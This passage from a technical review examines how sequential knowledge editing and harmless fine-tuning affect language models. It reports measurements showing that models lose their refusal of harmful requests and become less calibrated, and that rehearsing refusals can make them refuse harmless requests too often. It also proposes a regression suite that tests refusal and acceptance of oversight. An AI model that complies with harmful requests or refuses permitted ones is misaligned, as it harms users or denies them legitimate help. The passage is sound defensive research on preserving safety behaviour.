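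They also repeated the edits in three rounds of 1,000. The first round inserted the correct answers, the second replaced them with false ones, and the third put the correct answers back. This is close to an A–B, A–C, A–B experiment. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the correct answers, as percentages.

| Editor | Writes the answer | Chooses it after round 1 | Chooses it after round 3 |
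|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 33.7 | – |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 34.2 |

RLEdit and UltraEdit changed the model's written answers far more than its choices from a list of options. AlphaEdit changed both by a similar amount, so editing weights does not inevitably produce surface compliance. Whether the model has kept its old "belief" is also less clear than that name suggests, because a list of options is a different prompt from the one used in the edit. UltraEdit does not locate the subject of the sentence, so it may store the new answer under a key that depends more on the wording. If so, the edit would have failed to generalize to the new prompt.

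Gu and colleagues also placed a passage supporting the old answer before the question. With AlphaEdit, the model then chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time. The passage also lowered the unedited model's rate, from 33.7% to 14.0%. The edited model's low rate may therefore not reflect the return of a buried memory, since a model that relies on its prompt would favor the old answer whatever its weights contained.

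All three editors did worse in the third round than in the first, although they were inserting the same answers. If edits left savings, restoring an answer should have been easier the second time. Gu and colleagues conclude that conflicting edits leave residues that make a memory harder to restore. But the number of edits could also explain the decline, because the model had undergone 3,000 edits by the end of round 3 and only 1,000 by the end of round 1. Repeating the experiment with 1,000 unrelated edits as the second round would separate the effect of the conflict from that of the number of edits.

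### Erased knowledge that partly returns

Some methods delete knowledge without replacing it. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) tested one called AI Engram, which calculates a change to the weights in every layer to remove a concept. Schessl removed three associations in turn from three small models: the Eiffel Tower with Paris, the Colosseum with Rome, and insulin with the pancreas.

In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the loss on the Eiffel Tower answer rose from 0.05 to 8.91 when Schessl removed that answer. It then fell to 5.21 when Schessl removed the Colosseum answer and to 4.85 after the insulin answer was removed, although nobody had retrained the model on the Eiffel Tower. The Eiffel Tower answer's probability per token went from about 95% to 0.01% and then back up to 0.8%. That is a large relative increase, but the model was still very unlikely to say "Paris".

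The return was less clear in the other models. In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss rose further before it fell from 13.20 to 9.88. TinyLlama-1.1B showed little recall of the fact to begin with, and its loss hardly moved. The changes to Qwen2 were also much larger, at 81% of the size of the original weights, compared with 31% to 34% in the others. Such damage could raise the probability of a common word like "Paris" without restoring any memory. A savings test could help distinguish this effect from a restored memory, but Schessl did not include any retraining.

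The evidence that order matters is stronger. Schessl removed knowledge of the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in both orders, and the resulting models differed by 81% to 100% of the size of the combined change. For the Eiffel Tower and the programming language Python, which have little in common, the difference was 47% to 68%. In Qwen3, the loss on the Colosseum, which neither removal targeted, was 0.85 in one order and 6.50 in the other.

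The inputs that each layer received for untouched concepts also drifted further with every removal in all three models. The experiments covered only small models, six concepts and one removal strength. Still, the results show that a developer can't verify a deletion once and assume it will hold after later edits.

### Which classical findings transfer

French's account of forgetting should transfer to model editing, because overlap and output error also determine how much an edit disturbs other outputs. The advantage of learning items together should transfer wherever an editor does not account for the overlap between successive edits. The size of that advantage will depend on the method, since batching has opposite effects on MEMIT and FT-M. Hetherington and Seidenberg's warning that a wrong answer doesn't prove the memory is gone also holds for fine-tuned language models, but it is still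 only a possibility for models that have collapsed under editing.

The speed of forgetting in the adding network can't predict how many edits a given language model will withstand, because the network was tiny and had no earlier training. The loss of A–B after A–C also doesn't measure harm when an edit is meant to replace B.

McRae and Hetherington's result should hold for new facts that fit what a model already knows, but it gives little reason to expect the same for edits that replace an existing answer, even a wrong one. A direct test would use one editor on one model to compare true additions, true corrections and false replacements, with key overlap matched across the three groups. If pretraining protects against interference as it did in their 1993 study, the additions should do the least damage.

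Savings must be measured differently for ROME and MEMIT, because they calculate their weight changes directly and have no learning curve to shorten. One option is to compare the size of the change needed to restore a fact with the size of the change that first inserted it. Another is Zheng's method of retraining on some of the lost facts and testing the rest, which works however the model lost them.

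## Do behaviors required by a specification survive many edits?

A developer who edits a model's facts also needs the model to keep refusing harmful requests, admitting uncertainty and following the chain of command. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether a model still refuses harmful requests after hundreds or thousands of harmless edits. The available evidence comes from two safety benchmarks, some tests of instruction following and confidence, and experiments on harmless fine-tuning.

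### Why a behavior is not like a fact

ROME can change where a model places the Space Needle because one key stands for the Space Needle. Requests that a model should refuse share no single key, since a user can ask for a bomb by name, describe one indirectly or list some chemicals and ask how to combine them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, ran into this problem when they tried to make models safer by editing them. Editing methods usually use the subject of a sentence to find where to edit, but harmful requests often have no clear subject, and the harm in a reply depends on the meaning of the whole text rather than on particular words.

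Their own editor, DINM, compares the model's internal vectors for a safe and an unsafe reply to the same request. It picks the layer where the two differ most and trains part of that layer on the safe reply. After one such edit to Llama2-7B-Chat, the share of safe replies to other harmful questions rose from 46.6% to 96.6%. DINM also adds a short instruction to every request, which may account for some of the gain. Changing one layer seems to have shifted a behavior across many prompts, whereas an edit to the Space Needle's location should not affect what the model says about other buildings. An accidental change might likewise make replies to many prompts less safe.

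The interference formula gives another reason for concern. Requests for help with crimes are presumably rare in the Wikipedia sample, so the preservation covariance may do little to protect their keys, though nobody seems to have measured this.

Standard locality tests would not reveal such damage, because their prompts cover facts such as which sports other athletes play. They also give every unintended change the same weight. *Flex Tape Can’t Fix That* (2024) argues that some changes do more harm than others. In its example, GPT-J wrote biased text after a MEMIT edit related to gender, which is worse than getting one more fact wrong.

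### Safety scores of edited models

The most direct evidence comes from *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, in which Li and colleagues ran two safety benchmarks on their edited models. TruthfulQA has 817 multiple-choice questions with popular misconceptions among the wrong answers. In ToxiGen, the model classifies statements as hateful or not. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two chat models, along with their MMLU scores.

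| Editor and model | Test | Unedited | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama2-7B-chat | TruthfulQA | 30.2 | 29.1 | 25.0 | 29.7 |
| | ToxiGen | 51.8 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 51.4 |
| | MMLU | 45.2 | 44.2 | 27.0 | 0.1 |
| ROME, Mistral-7B-Instruct | TruthfulQA | 39.2 | 38.7 | 26.4 | 28.3 |
| | ToxiGen | 49.0 | 47.4 | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| | MMLU | 53.5 | 53.1 | 41.2 | 18.8 |
| MEMIT, Llama2-7B-chat | TruthfulQA | 30.2 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 24.7 |
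| | ToxiGen | 51.8 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 49.0 |
| | MMLU | 45.2 | 47.0 | 46.8 | 44.9 |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B-Instruct | TruthfulQA | 39.2 | 39.2 | 38.1 | 23.5 |
| | ToxiGen | 49.0 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 58.4 |
| | MMLU | 53.5 | 53.6 | 53.3 | 0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that even dozens of edits can compromise a model's safety. The evidence is weak after 20 edits. For example, the drop from 30.2% to 29.1% on TruthfulQA is a difference of nine questions. The losses are clear after 50 ROME edits, but the MMLU score has also fallen, so the model may have become worse overall.

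After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama2-7B-chat's MMLU score had hardly changed, but it got 45 fewer TruthfulQA questions right. The base model's TruthfulQA score fell by about as much, from 25.2% to 19.2%, while its MMLU score fell only from 45.9% to 44.3%. This is the best sign in the data that truthfulness can suffer before general knowledge does. But the edits were false statements from CounterFact, and they may have made the model more likely to give false answers in general. Repeating the test with true edits would help settle this.

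Between the 50th and the 100th ROME edit, both safety scores rose in all four models tested (the two chat models and their base versions), while MMLU fell to zero or nearly zero in three of them. The highest ToxiGen score, 58.4%, belongs to a Mistral model that scored zero on MMLU. Li and colleagues suspect that the safety scores rose because the edits severely disrupted the models' knowledge.

This can happen because of how the tests are scored. For MMLU, the model has to write its answer. For the two safety tests, the software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, so it records an answer even for a model that writes only gibberish. Many of the ruined models scored exactly 56.67% or 43.33% on ToxiGen. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if some models labeled every statement hateful and others labeled none hateful. On TruthfulQA, several ruined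 models scored 23.5%.

ToxiGen can't show whether editing caused a loss, because the unedited models scored below the 56.67% that a broken model can get by always giving the same answer. Llama2-7B-chat scored 51.8%, and the base models scored about 43%.

Even sensitive versions of these tests would be weak proxies for the behavior a specification requires. A model could recognize hate speech and still write it. TruthfulQA measures whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions, which depends on knowledge as well as honesty. A model could score well on it and still state guesses as certainties. Neither test requires the model to decide whose instructions to follow.

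### Instruction following after thousands of edits

*CrispEdit* (2026) introduces an editing method and includes a test closer to everyday use, IFEval, which measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 zsRE edits.

| Method | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 69.3 | 50.7 |
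| MEMIT | 22.9 | 0.0 | 51.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 52.7 | 47.7 | 46.3 |
| Adam-NSCL | 69.2 | 29.6 | 50.8 |
| Fine-tuning on all the facts together | 69.3 | 45.0 | 48.7 |
| Fine-tuning in sequence | 68.8 | 19.4 | 52.8 |
| UltraEdit | 69.3 | 72.5 | 51.8 |
| CrispEdit in sequence | 67.8 | 70.2 | 53.6 |

After the MEMIT edits, the model could not follow a single instruction, yet its TruthfulQA score was slightly higher than before. With Adam-NSCL, a training method that avoids directions used by old inputs, the model kept almost all of its MMLU score but lost more than half its IFEval score. Fine-tuning did the same kind of damage, and did more when the facts arrived in sequence. Adam-NSCL and fine-tuning on all the facts together showed the same pattern with facts from CounterFact and from WikiBigEdit, a third dataset. So a preserved MMLU score is no evidence that a model still follows users' instructions.

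Editing doesn't always cause these losses. UltraEdit and CrispEdit both left instruction following intact. However, when the model had to write its answers freely, only about a fifth of UltraEdit's edits worked, compared with more than 70% of the edits CrispEdit made in sequence.

IFEval tests only a small part of the chain of command. A model may keep to a word limit and still obey the wrong person when a user and a developer disagree, though a model that can't keep to a word limit is unlikely to respect a developer's instructions.

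*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports on models after a far larger number of edits, 500,000. Its table of results at that scale covers the edited facts, rephrasings of them and unrelated facts, but not refusal, honesty or instruction following.

### Does the model still know when it is right?

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should be truthful about its uncertainty. This is easier if the model's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

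Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, checked the calibration of ten models on facts that had been edited. With ROME and with IKE, a method that puts the new fact in the prompt, the models mostly became underconfident when the question was reworded, assigning the new answer a lower probability than their accuracy justified. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest this happens because editing methods are designed only to make the new answer more probable than its rivals, not to raise its probability further. They left the effect of many edits for later work.

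*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability* (Anand, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 174 unedited facts after 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits to other facts. Anand gave the model short passages about these facts. Some agreed with the remembered answer, some presented a genuine update, and others made a false claim, either plainly or with a show of authority. For each passage, Anand compared the probabilities of the remembered answer and a competing one, and used the size of the difference as the model's confidence in its choice.

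If a model's confidence is useful, the model makes few mistakes where it is most confident, so a system built on it can answer those questions and skip the rest. The edits weakened this link, raising the error rate in the most confident quarter of the model's decisions from 21.7% to 34.2%. A summary measure of error across all confidence levels rose by 0.107 after cautious LoRA training and by 0.102 after MEMIT. Random weight changes as large as the LoRA changes raised it by only 0.005. Even random changes severe enough to cut the MMLU score from 62.75% to 37.25% raised it less, by 0.088, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

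Anand stresses that the LoRA-edited model's MMLU score was exactly what it had been before editing. However, all the MMLU scores are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests a sample of 400 questions and a margin of error of several points. The LoRA-edited model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text, and its perplexity rose from 9.8 to 29.0. Editing also hurt performance on a more practical task, answering questions from three retrieved documents, two of them misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after LoRA and to 45.4% after MEMIT.

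Expected calibration error, the usual calibration score, did not capture most of this. It measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and was 0.296 before editing, 0.299 after LoRA and 0.311 after MEMIT. After an AlphaEdit run that reduced the model's MMLU score to 27.5%, barely above guessing, the error was only 0.273. As with ToxiGen, a badly damaged model can score better than an intact one.

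Anand also found that three of five model-editor combinations fell to chance accuracy on MMLU after 1,000 edits, even though all the edits still counted as successful and locality looked normal. Anand used the published settings, except that the preservation covariance came from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000. The smaller sample may have contributed to the failures of MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

### What harmless fine-tuning does to refusals

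Researchers have tested refusals much more thoroughly after fine-tuning than after editing. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained models on three harmless tasks in a row, with 5,000 examples each: writing code, summarizing news in German and answering science questions. Before training and after each task, they gave each model 240 harmful requests and had a second model judge whether it had complied.

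Averaged over all six possible task orders, compliance rose from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama-3-8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral-7B. It rose in every order, but by very different amounts. Llama's final compliance ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. Its compliance after the science questions was 10.4% when they came first, but averaged 47.7% when they came last. The damage did not always grow with each task. In one order, Mistral's compliance fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the last task, though it stayed above its starting level.

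Repeated training on one kind of task can also cause the damage. Three rounds of training on code alone raised compliance by 17.5 percentage points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama. Compliance rose less in Gemma-2-9B, from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat this loss as catastrophic forgetting. Safety training is the first task and the user's data is the second, much as McCloskey and Cohen's network learned the ones and then the twos. They found that Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B became less safe after training on school arithmetic, film reviews or code. Rehearsing safety examples during the new training reduced this loss.

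### The first few tokens

To explain why training on German news summaries would affect refusals, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite Qi and colleagues, who argue that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A model usually continues as it began, refusing after "I can't help" and helping after "Sure, here is", so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening. This is often called shallow alignment, and it leaves the behavior dependent on a few early tokens that later training can easily shift.

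Whether a model refuses a harmful request can be sensitive to later changes in its weights. If it opens its reply with a refusal 99% of the time, its log odds of refusing are ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6. Changes that halve the log odds to 2.3 still leave it refusing 91% of the time, but its failures rise from 1% to about 9%. If the model always picks its most probable opening, it keeps refusing until the log odds have fallen by more than 4.6, and then it fails every time.

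For comparison, Gu, Huang and colleagues found that editing shifted the log probabilities of answers to unrelated questions by 2.46 to 6.32 on average, depending on the editing method. Those were factual answers, and a shift in one answer's log probability differs from a shift in the odds between two replies. But shifts of that size could matter if they affected the first words of a refusal.

Shallow alignment also fits the finding by Zheng and colleagues that training on ten refusals restored a model's lost refusals almost completely. If alignment is shallow, refusals would be easy to lose and to restore, because the model would retain most of what it learned about harmful requests.

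### How editing differs from fine-tuning

Llama's rise from 5.8% to 33.5% is not a forecast for edited models, because fine-tuning on tasks shows the model thousands of requests followed at once by a helpful reply, so every example favors answering over refusing. A general push toward answering would also explain why, in the same experiments, Llama-3-8B became less likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous. It originally refused 72.4% of them, but only 12.3% after the three tasks.

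A factual edit contains no request or reply. One edit might make "Paris" follow "The Space Needle is in", and the next might change something unrelated. The edits' effects on the opening of a refusal should therefore vary in direction and partly cancel, so the damage should grow more slowly. MEMIT also changes the feed-forward networks of a few layers, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained attention matrices in every layer.

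Other differences make editing more dangerous. An editor makes the model fit each fact almost completely, and with MEMIT, residuals can grow until the weights are many times their original size, at which point no behavior is likely to survive.

It is therefore plausible that a few dozen edits with ROME or MEMIT weaken refusals less than three rounds of fine-tuning do, and that thousands of edits with a poorly controlled editor destroy them. The fine-tuning results apply most directly to editors that are forms of fine-tuning, such as LoRA. Even for these editors, the training material differs, since a list of facts doesn't teach a model to comply with requests the way a set of solved tasks does.

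### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose an edited model refuses every harmful request in a test. How often might it still fail in use? If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is close to 3/*n*.

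| Prompts without a failure | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 240 | 1.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model can pass all 300 prompts and still fail on one in every hundred harmful requests. A model that fails once in a thousand requests has only a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 prompts. One failure among the 300 raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%, and the developer would then need 473 prompts in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1%.

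The formula assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble what users will ask. Different wordings of the same request may not be independent, so 300 prompts made from ten wordings of each of 30 requests count as fewer than 300 independent prompts. If the model treats all ten wordings of a request alike, they count as only 30, and the bound is 9.5%.

Errors by the judge also affect the measured failure rate. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether replies were safe, and it was about 97% accurate. At that rate it would mislabel about nine replies in 300, three times as many as the failures the test is meant to detect. People can check the replies a classifier flags, but to find the failures it misses they would have to read every reply. If the judge misses a fifth of all failures, a test of 300 prompts that finds no failures bounds the failure rate at about 1.25%.

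Many models fail some prompts before anyone edits them. Llama-3-8B complied with 14 of the 240 harmful requests in the fine-tuning experiments and refused 226. The useful measure is how many of those 226 it complies with after editing. If it still refuses all 226, the rate of new failures among such requests is below 1.3%.

Bounding the failure rates of several behaviors at once also takes more prompts. With six bounds, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 26%. To be 95% confident that all six failure rates are below 1%, a developer needs about 480 prompts without a failure for each behavior.

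### A regression suite for edited models

A model that is edited repeatedly needs a regression suite, the fixed set of tests that software developers rerun after each change to check that old functions still work. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments are nearly a template for one, because they measured harmful compliance and task scores along the sequence of edits and refusals of harmless requests at the end. A suite based on a specification would cover more behaviors.

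| Behavior | Test prompts | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Harmful requests of many kinds, some of which mention edited subjects | The model gives real help |
| Helping with harmless requests | Requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program | The model refuses or writes nonsense |
| Admitting uncertainty | Unedited questions of varying difficulty, each with a request to state confidence | The model states a wrong answer with high confidence |
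| Following the chain of command | Conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's | The model follows the lower-ranked instruction |
| Accepting oversight | Tasks in which someone with authority corrects or stops the model | The model evades the correction or carries on |
| General usefulness | Short programs, arithmetic and letters, all written out in full | The model fails a task that it completed before editing |

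The second and last rows are checks on the first, which can be misleading on its own. A model that answers every prompt with an empty string would get a perfect score for refusing harmful requests, because it never helps with a crime.

Harmful requests that mention edited subjects are worth including because any damage should show up in them first. After an edit to a fact about the Space Needle, for example, a request for help vandalizing it produces a key close to the edited one. All prompts should also include the instructions the model will have in actual use, since Yang and colleagues found that adding a task instruction lowered the scores of every editing method they tested.

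The suite should run before the first edit and then at widening intervals, for example after 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 edits. Llama2-7B lost nearly all its MMLU score between the 20th and the 100th ROME edit, so a first check after 1,000 edits would have come far too late. An extra run makes sense whenever an edit moves the weights much further than usual, as the disabling edits did. To save time, a developer can use a few hundred prompts at most checks and several thousand before releasing the model.

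If a check fails, the developer can return to the last saved version that passed and look for the cause. Testing the version halfway between the passing and failing versions, and repeating this on the half where the failure first appears, narrows 500 edits down to one in nine steps. This works only if the failure persists once it appears, and Mistral's partial recovery during fine-tuning suggests that it may not. The edit found this way may also be only the last of many that each did a little damage. Applying it alone to a fresh copy of the model would show whether it causes the failure by itself.

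Before trusting the suite, a developer should run it twice on the unedited model to see how much the scores vary by chance. Making random weight changes of the same size as the edits, as Anand did, also helps show whether the harm comes from the edits' content or merely from disturbing the weights. One editing sequence is not enough to approve a method. When Anand applied the same 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in three orders, the model scored 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.8% on MMLU.

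## Does rehearsal carry over to editing?

A regression suite can detect that an edited model has lost a behavior, but it can't prevent the loss. The oldest remedy for catastrophic interference is rehearsal, in which a network keeps practicing some old items while it learns new ones. McCloskey and Cohen's network learned every sum when it practiced them all together, so complete rehearsal works, at least on that scale. Repeating a language model's whole training for every edit is impractical, so rehearsal is useful for editing only if practicing a small sample of old material protects the rest.

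### Three rehearsal schedules

In *Catastrophic Forgetting, Rehearsal and Pseudorehearsal* (1995), Anthony Robins compared ways of choosing such a sample. His network had 32 input units, 16 hidden units and 32 output units. It learned 20 base items together and then 10 more one at a time, practicing three old items alongside each new one.

In recency rehearsal, which Ratcliff had tried before, the rehearsed items are the three that the network learned most recently. In random rehearsal, Robins picked three old items at random and kept them until the network had learned the new item. In sweep rehearsal, Robins made a new random selection of three old items for every pass. Recency rehearsal did little to prevent forgetting and random rehearsal did better, but only sweep rehearsal kept the base items largely intact.

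Recency rehearsal fails because the base items get no practice from the fourth new item on, when the three most recent items are all new. Random rehearsal can also miss base items. If it picks from everything learned so far, a base item has a 27% chance of never being picked while the network learns the ten new items.

Sweep rehearsal takes no more practice than random rehearsal. Suppose the network needs 100 passes to learn a new item. Both schedules then include 300 practice trials on old items. Random rehearsal gives 100 trials to each of three items, while sweep rehearsal gives about 15 to each of the 20 base items. Most of the 100 trials per item in random rehearsal are wasted, because once an old item produces the right output again, there is no error left to correct. Random rehearsal also does nothing to stop the weights from moving in directions that matter only to the other 17 items.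 Sweep rehearsal gives every old item a small correction soon after the new item disturbs it, which is closer to training on all the items together.

### Rehearsal without the old items

Rehearsal requires the old training items, which may no longer be available. Robins's solution was pseudorehearsal. Before training the network on a new item, Robins gave it random inputs and recorded its outputs. Each input and its output formed a pseudoitem. Robins then trained the network on the new item along with pseudoitems drawn from this pool, as in ordinary rehearsal. This protected the base items well, though not quite as well as rehearsing the items themselves.

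Robins treated the network as a function from inputs to outputs to explain why practicing responses to noise preserves real memories. The pseudoitems record the function's value at many points. Training that holds those values in place while fitting the new item has to change the function mainly near the new item, which helps preserve the old items even though none of them is in the pool.

Frean and Robins (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in simple networks*, analyzed pseudorehearsal in linear networks, where the mathematics is tractable. They showed that it can fail with low-dimensional inputs but is guaranteed to succeed with high-dimensional ones under fairly general conditions. In the high-dimensional case, the best version of the method is equivalent to a simple modification of the delta rule.

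ROME's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a linear memory rehearses many random patterns whose entries are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and *C*₀ comes from those patterns. Like keys with a shared component, two such patterns overlap before weighting, in this case by about 0.5, and weighting by *C*₀ removes most of that overlap. This has nearly the same effect as subtracting the new pattern's average from each of its entries before applying the delta rule. With only 32 inputs, the remaining overlap averages 0.03 but varies by about 0.17 either way between old items. That variation is more than five times as large as with 1,000 inputs.

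Rehearsal gives a linear memory extra protection only when the rehearsal inputs have something in common with the old ones. If the entries of the noise inputs were −1 or 1 with equal probability, *C*₀ would weight all directions equally, and rehearsal would lead to the same change as the plain delta rule.

Later researchers therefore looked for more realistic inputs. Atkinson (2020) used a generator network to produce them in deep reinforcement learning, where a network learns tasks from rewards. Rehearsing these generated inputs was about as effective at preventing forgetting as rehearsing real data from earlier tasks. Over a longer sequence of tasks, the network typically forgot gradually rather than abruptly.

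### MEMIT already rehearses

MEMIT looks for weights *Ŵ* that fit both the new key-value pairs and the old ones. It has no list of the old pairs, because nobody knows exactly which keys and values a model stored during training. Meng and colleagues get around this by assuming that training left the layer's weights *W*₀ as the best possible fit to the old pairs. The total squared error on those pairs then splits into two parts:

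Σ‖*Ŵk* − *m*‖² = Σ‖*W*₀*k* − *m*‖² + Σ‖*Ŵk* − *W*₀*k*‖²

Here *k* is an old key and *m* is the value stored for it. An edit can't change the first sum on the right, so only the second matters. The second sum doesn't contain *m*, and it measures how far the layer's outputs move from its current outputs. Preserving the old memories is therefore equivalent to preserving the layer's current outputs.

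MEMIT uses a form of pseudorehearsal. Its inputs are substitutes for the unknown old items, and its targets are the network's own outputs. Unlike Robins's method, it takes its inputs from real text instead of random noise and solves for the result directly instead of through training. In effect, it runs sweep rehearsal over the whole sample until no further improvement is possible.

French and Chater came close to this idea in *Using noise to compute error surfaces in connectionist networks* (2002). An error surface gives the error for every possible setting of the weights. They used pseudoitems to approximate the surface for the old items, added the surface for the new ones, and trained the network to minimize the sum. This significantly reduced catastrophic interference. In a nonlinear network, this method only approximates the old surface, but for a single linear layer, *C*₀ describes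 exactly how the squared error on the sampled keys grows as the weights change.

For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues computed *C*₀ from 100,000 samples of Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and gave it a weight of λ = 15,000. The old keys therefore outweigh a single new fact by 15,000 to 1, but they outweigh a batch of 10,000 facts by only 1.5 to 1. Rehearsing the old keys more heavily by raising λ took no extra training and improved the edited model's fluency and its answers about neighboring subjects, but fewer edits worked and they carried over less well to paraphrases. The overall score was highest at a weight of about 10,000.

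MEMIT's rehearsal shares a weakness with pseudorehearsal when edits are applied sequentially, because its targets are the layer's outputs at the time of each update. If the first 100 edits have shifted the output for some old key, the next edit preserves the shifted output. Using the original model's outputs as permanent targets would correct this drift, but it would also erase the first 100 edits unless the editor rehearsed those too.

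The editor built by Liu and colleagues in effect does this, because its running total of past keys covers both the old text and all earlier edits. Its high success rate after 10,000 edits is therefore also the strongest evidence that rehearsal carries over to editing, although the editor did poorly at preserving unrelated answers.

### What an encyclopedia leaves out

The Wikipedia sample probably leaves much else in a conversation unprotected besides requests for help with crimes. Articles contain few system prompts or refusals, and none of the special markers that separate turns. But requests and articles share many words, so they may produce some similar keys.

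The obvious remedy is to add conversations to the sample. In the earlier two-dimensional example, an edit has the key (0.6, 0.8), and the sample contains four keys at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). Suppose (1, 0) stands for encyclopedia text and (0, 1) for the start of a refusal. Adding three keys at (0, 1) changes *C*₀ from diag(4, 1) to diag(4, 4). The table shows the share of the residual that reaches each key, with a third row for a sample in which refusals outnumber encyclopedia text.

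| Preservation covariance | Encyclopedia text (1, 0) | Refusal (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| diag(4, 1) | 0.21 | 1.10 |
| diag(4, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| diag(4, 16) | 1.15 | 0.38 |

With equal numbers of both keys, the disturbance to the refusal falls by about a quarter, but the disturbance to encyclopedia text nearly triples. Reducing the refusal's share to 0.38 disturbs the encyclopedia text by more than the residual. With MEMIT, which can fall short of the new value, the edit would also become weaker, achieving 42% of the intended change with diag(4, 1) and 20% with diag(4, 4).

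The tradeoff should be less severe in a real layer, depending on how many of the layer's thousands of dimensions the two kinds of text leave unused. The developer also has to decide how much weight to give each kind of text. Using a sample of Wikipedia articles sets these weights by default.

Adding whole conversations to the sample may not be enough. If safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, the keys that matter most for refusals come from the end of the request and the start of the reply. A long conversation contains hundreds of other tokens that would outweigh these few in a simple average, so the sample would need to give these few extra weight.

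### Replaying refusals during fine-tuning

Researchers have tested rehearsal of refusals in fine-tuning, where they usually call it replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado included it in their October 2026 experiments with three harmless tasks in a row. They mixed the same 500 replay examples into each task's 5,000 examples, so replay made up about 9% of the data. Of the replay examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer.

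Replay counted for more than the 9% figure indicates, because the training procedure averages the error on replay examples separately from the error on task examples. A single replay example in a batch can therefore count as much as all the task examples together.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the examples in two ways. Supervised replay trains the model to produce the supplied reply, as in ordinary rehearsal. Distillation trains it to match the scores that the original model gave to every possible next token at each point in that reply. This resembles pseudorehearsal, except that the targets stay fixed as the model changes. The table shows percentages averaged over three task orders. XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard consist of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

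| Model and training | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses XSTest requests | Refuses OR-Bench-Hard requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Supervised replay | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
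| Distillation | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Supervised replay made both models refuse nearly all harmful requests, but they also refused about a quarter of the XSTest requests. Distillation kept both models close to their original behavior. This worked well for Llama, which already refused most harmful requests, but poorly for Mistral, which had complied with half of them.

Distillation preserves a model's behavior with few side effects, so it suits a model that already behaves as its specification requires. Otherwise, replay has to teach the missing behavior, and supervised replay taught these models to refuse too much. MEMIT's preservation term, like distillation, only preserves existing behavior, so adding refusals to *C*₀ could help a model keep the refusals it has but would not make it refuse anything new.

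Of the forms of replay, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested only the combination of both methods in all six task orders. Compliance with harmful requests ended between 6.2% and 8.8% in Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% in Llama. In Gemma-2-9B it averaged 2.1%, the same as before training. Replay hardly affected what the models learned. For example, Mistral's final score for code stayed between 53 and 54 points with every method.

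All 500 replayed examples came from one dataset, WildJailbreak, but Mistral also complied much less often with harmful requests from three other collections. This is encouraging for editing, because a developer can't list every request that a model should refuse.

The mix of rehearsal examples matters as well as the number. In two task orders with Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share of harmless requests among the 500 examples from 30% to 50%. The model's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, and its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by 1 to 6 points. Rehearsing only refusals is therefore likely to produce a model that refuses too often.

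They also measured how training with and without replay changed each model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests. In Mistral, the direction's cosine similarity to the original fell to 0.74 after training on the tasks alone and to 0.72 with supervised replay. Yet the first model complied with 69.6% of harmful requests and the second with 1.0%. The amount of internal change is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has become more or less safe. *C*₀ limits internal change in one layer, so an editor that uses it still needs a behavioral test of refusals.

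### Smaller doses and hostile data

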